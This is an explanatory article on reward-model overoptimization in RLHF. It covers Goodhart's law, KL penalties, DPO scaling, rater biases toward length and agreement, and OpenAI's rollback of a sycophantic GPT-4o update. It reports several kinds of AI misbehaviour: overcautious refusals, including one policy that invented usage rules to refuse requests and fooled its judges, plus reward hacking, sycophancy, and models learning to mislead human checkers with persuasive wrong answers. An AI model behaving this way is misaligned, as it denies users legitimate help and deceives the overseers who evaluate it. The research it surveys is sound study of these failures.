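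The policy's size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the reward model sooner. They tested only these two sizes.

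*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a later experiment in which larger policies peaked earlier in training. The policies learned to write stories through an online version of DPO, which keeps sampling new pairs of stories from the current policy. A language model judge picked the better story in each pair, and the gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for stories on Reddit. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended at about 460. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2022 result, because it compares policies at the same training step rather than the same KL divergence.

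Results from both studies favor a larger judge. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, and got better stories with a 14-billion-parameter judge than with a 4-billion-parameter one, so it can be worth making a reward model larger than the policy it trains.

The optimization method also matters. PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, but Gao and colleagues found the two methods more similar when compared at the same proxy score. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

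### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues left out the KL penalty in most of their runs. When they varied it, a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance stayed the same. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

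Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller language models as judges to imitate its scores. When these judges scored answers without reasoning first, the training score rose while the gold score fell. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent this.

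The equivalence with early stopping doesn't always hold, though. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training in rounds and replacing the reference policy with the current one at the start of each round. This gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence than either using a weaker penalty from the start or keeping the original reference policy and weakening the penalty each round. If only KL divergence mattered, the methods should have performed equally well. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

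A penalty also leaves the reward model's mistakes uncorrected. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" for this reason. In the three-answer example, no choice of λ makes the reward model prefer A to C; λ only changes how much that mistake matters.

A developer needs evidence besides the proxy score to decide when to stop optimizing. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does better on its training examples but worse by the same measure on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, so checking the proxy score on held-out prompts won't reveal the problem.

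A second reward model can help show when to stop optimizing. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method can only catch errors that the two models don't share, and models trained by the same team on the same kind of data probably share many.

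For best-of-n, the corresponding decision is how many answers, n, to sample. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which raising n must eventually lower the true reward, and offers HedgeTune, a method for finding the best n.

Developers can also optimize too little. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of DPO's regularization coefficient, which corresponds to λ. The smallest, 0.002, produced the best stories by the gold standard, with a peak rating of 1,122 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 357 for the largest, 0.1. By their smoothed estimates, even the least restrained policy had moved less than 1 nat from its starting point, so these runs were probably still on the rising part of the curve.

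### Goodhart's law

The rise and fall is a case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The more familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the law in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized his version a year later.

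David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018. The mildest is *regressional* Goodhart, which appears whenever the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates won't be the best players.

For a reward model, suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed and measured from their averages. Among answers with score s, the average quality is

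s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better in quality, and the other point is luck. If both variances are 1, the best of 16 answers will on average score 2.5 points above the mean and be 1.25 points better. For the best of 1,000, those figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. Half the apparent gain is real however many answers are sampled, so regressional Goodhart makes the score overstate the improvement but doesn't make quality fall with further optimization. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else had to be causing the decline they measured.

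Gao and colleagues mostly blamed *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization produces unusual outputs for which the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose that longer answers were better in all the comparisons the reward model trained on. The model would learn that longer is better, and the policy would then write answers far longer than any in those comparisons, past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues linked β to this effect, and interpreted the shortfall between the early climb in the proxy score and α as the regressional part. This reading of the curves is plausible, but they didn't measure the two effects separately.

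*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart on their curves.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes *adversarial* Goodhart as the case where adversaries try to game the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

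One recent example at least looks adversarial. In the experiments with gpt-oss-120b, Liu and colleagues also trained policies with judges that reasoned before scoring. An 8-billion-parameter policy learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that each request supposedly violated, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. Both the training judge and the gold model gave these answers high scores. We can't tell from the outputs alone whether the policy was trying to deceive its judge or had picked up a habit that happened to earn high scores. Either way, a graph of the gold score would have looked excellent, because the gold model had the same weakness as the training judge.

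### When large errors are common

The reassuring result for regressional Goodhart assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much the result depends on that rarity. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, since a few extreme days can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

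Suppose the chance of a score error larger than x points is 1/x². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000 points, and those errors average 2,000. If a policy changes to give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 20 points. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.08 nats, because 99% of its behavior hasn't changed. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a policy with the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.4 points.

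The policy can gain the same 20 points with an even smaller KL divergence. If it produces answers that the reward model overrates by more than a million points, it needs only one in every 100,000 tries, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.00015 nats. However strict the limit on KL divergence, some policy within it gets an enormous score while being hardly any better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

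They also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the ideal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that normal errors cause only a weak effect, but that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, the answers with the highest scores tend to get worse as their scores go up.

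Best-of-n is safer than a KL penalty when rewards are heavy-tailed. It can make an answer at most n times as likely, so raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred requires n to be at least 10,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart that is possible with a KL penalty.

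The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but training may not find them, since a one-in-a-million answer may never appear among the rollouts. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random token sequences and, for one of the models, 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03 points. They couldn't search every sequence, so a more exploitable one may exist.

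Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, which the hopeful theorem seems to rule out if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think it happened anyway because error and quality aren't independent. Whatever earns an undeserved high score may also make an answer worse, as padding does.

Dependence can also do damage in less obvious ways. A reward model might be exactly right about very good and very bad answers but make large, unbiased errors about ordinary ones. Its highest scores will then go to ordinary answers with large positive errors, because those errors can raise a score more than real quality does. Kwa and colleagues worked through a case like this with light-tailed errors and found that, in the limit of strong selection, the chosen answers were no better than average.

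### How much optimization the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

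√min(ln M, K)

Their argument treats optimization as a selection problem. Imagine a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. The trained policy has the results of M comparisons, made without knowing which prompt would come up, and picks one relevant answer. Aouad and colleagues proved that its average gain over the reference policy is at most

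σ · √(2 · min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

The bound has two halves. The KL budget gives one of them. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen answer is normally distributed, and a standard inequality limits how far K nats can move its average. For any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + t · σ²/2

The limit is tightest when the two terms are equal, at t = √(2K)/σ, and their sum is then σ√(2K).

The other half comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so picking one gives an average reward. At best, it can find the highest-reward answer among those it has learned about, and the highest of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 · ln N) above the mean.

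Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can get close to this bound. Their policy compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking, and then chooses the top-ranked relevant answer. This comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large. The result has the same form with noisy labels, but averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

If the gain follows the square root of ln M, the returns from extra data diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only 41%. The formula also implies that the budget K should grow in step with ln(pM), so doubling the dataset justifies about 0.7 more nats. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one pushes the policy beyond what the comparisons can support.

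With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.001, the rule gives a budget of 5.7 nats, or best-of-n with n at about 800. With a p of 0.01, it gives 8 nats and an n of about 8,000. But p is a simplified measure of how much the relevant answers to different prompts overlap, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing an initial one.

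To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, paired the answers, and labeled the pairs with the gold model. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the gold reward of best-of-n on 128 new prompts, for n up to 8,192, and recorded the peak.

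For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The result held up with exponential reweighting of the sampled answers in place of best-of-n, and with enough label noise to flip a third of the labels. The theory assumes that the gold rewards for individual prompts are normally distributed, but the result held even though they weren't quite.

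The evidence for the square root is weaker than it appears from these numbers. A curve based on plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxies, and with noisy labels it fit them very slightly better than the square root did. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies with clean labels, the square root fit significantly better. The experiment therefore strongly supports logarithmic returns to data but supports the exact formula less firmly. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't test the budget rule directly. Neither optimization method involved training a policy.

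The new formula agrees with the 2022 curves where they are rising. When d is small, the best-of-n curve is close to αd, which is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The fit is smooth from 600 comparisons upward, so a threshold like the one Gao and colleagues saw near 2,000 is unlikely here. The newer proxies may lack one because they started from much better language models.

At high KL divergence, the 2026 bound levels off while the 2022 curves turn down. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. A trained neural network is a worse estimator, particularly for unusual answers. The theory therefore gives an upper limit on the true reward achievable from the data, and the decline below that limit comes from errors like the one that favored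 answer C.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven regularization strengths for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

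Quality rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. With weak regularization, the policies often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, their form for best-of-n, fit about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall in quality than for a particular formula.

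The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant and showed little or no decline with IPO. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models resisted optimization better in the 2022 study. This may explain why the result seems to be the opposite of that study's finding about policy size.

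Smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of quality. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, the policies still overoptimized, which suggests that they were exploiting other features too.

The likely cause is that the comparisons leave most of the policy's behavior undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and a dataset of two comparisons, both between the first two answers, with each winning once. DPO's loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of those two answers by the same factor, and it doesn't depend on the probability of the third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two is optimal, and so is one that puts nearly all of it on the third, which no rater judged. In a small simulated environment, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences that weren't in the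 data.

A separate reward model can also be badly wrong about answers that nobody compared. But in ordinary RLHF, such an answer has to appear in a rollout before it can earn a high score, which gives developers a chance to notice it. Standard DPO doesn't sample during training, so developers may not notice the problem until they test the finished policy.

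## What human raters' mistakes let through

A reward model can predict its raters well and still give high scores to bad answers, because the raters chose bad answers. Collecting more comparisons from the same people won't fix this. Raters work quickly, often on subjects they don't know well, and they judge by whatever is easy to see, such as how long an answer is, how confident it sounds, or whether it agrees with the person asking.

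A slight bias in raters' choices can produce a large bias in the policy. Suppose raters pick the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, and a reward model learns nothing else from them. The Bradley-Terry loss then puts the longer answer's score ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, above the shorter one's. With λ at 0.04, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23/0.04), which is about 300. A policy that started from even odds would then write the longer answer more than 99% of the time. The actual effect is smaller because real reward models learn more than one thing and real training usually stops short of the ideal policy.

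### Length and formatting

Both numbers in that example come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tracks length from the comparisons to the finished policy, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three datasets. Only one of the datasets, WebGPT, had human raters, who compared long answers to open-ended questions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer wins | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
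|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Votes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Language model prompted to write better and worse answers | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

To calculate the last column, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared the policy's scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, so the researchers repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. Length still explained about 85% of the gain.

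WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for long answers, but its answers grew by far the most in length, so the raters can't be the whole explanation. Its reward model matched their choices only 61.5% of the time and exaggerated their preference for length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each pair during training, and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. In most pairs with large gaps, the longer answer scored higher, including many where the raters had picked the shorter one. When the researchers balanced the data so that long answers no longer had an edge, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Length seems to have been one of the few things this reward model could learn from the data.

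"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" also trained a policy without a learned reward model, rewarding it only for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the supervised model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may also have favored longer answers. But picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. The length-trained policy had therefore improved in some way besides length, possibly because the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition and left more descriptive writing as the easiest way to add words.

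More recent systems have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on process reward models and reports that they score longer reasoning steps higher even when the logic is unchanged. It also describes reasoning models that pad their output with repeated thoughts and pointless self-corrections. The language model that judged Beam's answers had a similar bias. None of these cases measures human raters directly, so the bias could have come from the judge or its training. The survey treats formatting and an authoritative tone as shortcuts of the same kind, since a policy can produce them easily and raters have often approved of answers that had them.

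### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

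To find out whether raters encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. Using only those features, a statistical model predicted the raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would win, and truthfulness also helped. The largest effect of any single feature on an answer's chance of winning was small, about 6 percentage points, similar to the lean toward length in WebGPT.

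Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that had helped train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and used the model to score answers that corrected the user against answers that convincingly agreed. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answer, because the researchers had picked it as the best of 4,096 samples, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

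Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the answers weren't flattering them. They had no internet access and often couldn't tell which answer was true.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback on users' work and repetition of their mistakes both increased. In another test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the answer with the highest score. About 75% of the selected answers went along with the misconception, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always preferred the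 truth made the selection. So the samples for most of these misconceptions included a truthful answer, but in about two thirds of those cases the reward model scored a sycophantic answer higher.

Whether raters are the main cause of sycophancy is another matter. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the origin in three small open models whose developers had released a saved version after each stage of training. They used three tests:

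- *Pushback* is how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when a user objects.
- *Opinions* is how often it sides with a user's stated view, where 50% would be neutral.
- *Social* averages several measures on personal questions, such as how often the model validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
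|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
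| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, and it happened during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out the raters' influence. All three models learned from preferences through DPO or a similar method, without a separate reward model. Much of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so those models' raters could have passed on a bias toward sycophancy through the example answers. Yang and colleagues also found an internal direction in each model that tracks sycophancy, and in all three families the preferred answers scored higher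 on it than the rejected ones. The comparisons therefore did push the models toward sycophancy, but the models were already quite sycophantic. A reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it, as Sharma and colleagues pointed out about Claude 2. In that respect, the filter's main failure was not removing sycophancy that was already there.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

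In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was trained more directly on users' approval, then withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT at the time, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trained its updates with several reward signals at once, which measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users liked it. The model's behavior depended on the weight of each signal. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

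OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift. OpenAI also found that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

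Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 1.0 (the numbers are invented). If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.94 to 0.64. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70. Once the thumbs signal has more than 40% of the weight, training favors the flattering reply, even though the main signal still correctly ranks the honest one higher.

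The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an example from Lambert, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet." The model called this "incredibly powerful" and went along with it.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The company had already discussed the risk and had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but these weren't yet part of the launch process. In A/B tests, where a small share of users received the new model, people seemed to like it. But those tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the good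 result was weak evidence that the training had gone right.

The expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, did notice something. Some of them said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions, even though the numbers looked good. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call."

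The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on May 2 attributed the shift to several changes and called this an early assessment. Neither describes a test that retrained the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so outsiders don't know how much of the shift that feedback caused.

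The company promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, and change how it collected feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

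### Answers that persuade without being right

People can often spot flattery once they know to look for it. Wrong answers that look right are harder to deal with, because they can also fool the developers who check the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

The first task was to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The second was to write a program that solves a difficult problem. Both tasks have known right answers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could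 write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. They observed that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness was a worse predictor of the verdicts, with a correlation of 0.49.

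| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers. With the task-specific reward model, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. Their effort hadn't dropped, since they used their full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on outputs produced after training.

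The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer functions and more tangled logic. People struggled to follow it and relied on their own simple tests, which the code passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

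When Wen and colleagues trained with the true answers as the reward, correctness improved and people accepted wrong answers far less often. That seems to support the conclusion that the flawed reward was responsible. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs in the code made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims.

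Their reply doesn't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The people in the 2024 study did make those mistakes, so it still shows that a policy can learn to get past human checks. It is much weaker evidence that normal RLHF produces this effect, and the numbers in the table shouldn't be taken as typical. But only one corrected experiment exists, and the original models were small by today's standards. A larger replication that trains current models and uses human judges would settle more than further argument about the old code.

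### Refusals and loss of variety

Raters can also follow their instructions exactly and still teach a model to refuse harmless requests. In 2023, a user asked Meta's Llama 2 chat model how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The model declined to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being." Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a similar request later that year.

People often described such models as having "too much RLHF." Lambert thinks this is inaccurate, because the developers had set the balance between safety and helpfulness in their data guidelines, and RLHF trained the models to match it. System prompts also played a part. If raters follow guidelines that favor caution whenever a request looks dangerous, and the data contain few harmless requests with alarming words, a reward model is unlikely to learn the difference between killing a process and killing a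 person. Lambert says such refusals have become less prominent, and that the accepted fix is to change the training data. These cases are anecdotes, though, and don't show how much each stage contributed.

Another complaint is that trained models sound alike. One proposed explanation is that raters slightly favor text that feels familiar. Suppose they prefer a familiar story opening to an unusual one 55% of the time. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, the score gap is 0.20. With λ at 0.04 and a starting model that uses both openings equally often, the ideal policy uses the familiar one 99.3% of the time, even though raters preferred the unusual one in 45% of comparisons.

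But variety can shrink for other reasons. Wang, Tian and colleagues point to research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where rewarding successful samples narrows the policy's output even though no human rater is involved. So a policy that always tells the same story is weak evidence about its raters' taste. Testing whether raters prefer the familiar would require comparisons between equally good answers that differ in familiarity.

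### Telling taste from error

Some of this may not be a mistake. A beginner asking how to fix a bicycle may want the long answer, and someone whose dog has just died probably doesn't want a list of things they could have done differently. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimize when it makes an answer more informative. If raters would still want something with full information, a reward model that captures that preference is working correctly.

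The defense is much weaker when an answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues paid people to find the right answer, so raters who accepted a false one failed by their own standards. The defense fits Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers slightly better, because they were stating a preference, but few people would knowingly choose a persuasive falsehood over a clear correction.

An experiment could separate error from taste more cleanly by asking the same people twice. Raters would first choose between a warm answer that endorses a mistake and a cooler one that corrects it. They would then see the relevant facts, take as much time as they liked, and choose again. If 60 of 100 people who picked the warm answer switched, those 60 choices were errors and the other 40 were closer to taste. Some people change their minds for no reason, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed,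 so a control group should choose twice without seeing any facts.

It would also help to vary one thing at a time, by showing raters answers that are warm and correct, cool and correct, warm and wrong, and cool and wrong. If raters like warmth equally in right and wrong answers, the reward model can learn it as a style preference. If warmth makes them accept more wrong answers, it interferes with their judgment, and the developer has a reason to correct for it even though raters enjoy it. The same design works for length, using pairs in which the longer answer adds either information or padding.

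Personal questions often have no right answer to check against. The ELEPHANT benchmark, the source of Yang and colleagues' social test, works around this by taking 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and retelling each one from the other person's side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is adjusting its verdict to whoever is asking. Legitimate demand for kindness doesn't explain this, because a model can be kind to both people and still give a consistent verdict.

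The hardest case is GPT-4o's users, who were rating replies to their own messages. Many of them did like the new model, and it isn't obvious that a company should overrule them. But a thumbs-up only records how someone feels right after reading a reply, so it can't show whether they were glad a month later that the model encouraged them to quit their job. OpenAI plans to account for this difference by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better measure of what people want, but it takes longer to collect, and someone who never discovers a mistake may stay satisfied with it.

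Overcorrecting for sycophancy also causes problems, because a user who objects to an answer is sometimes right. A model that never changed its answer would score a perfect zero on the pushback test but be useless to anyone who had spotted a real error. SycEval, the benchmark behind the test, therefore counts changes toward a correct answer separately from changes away from one, and developers need to look at both. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update.

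### How current models compare

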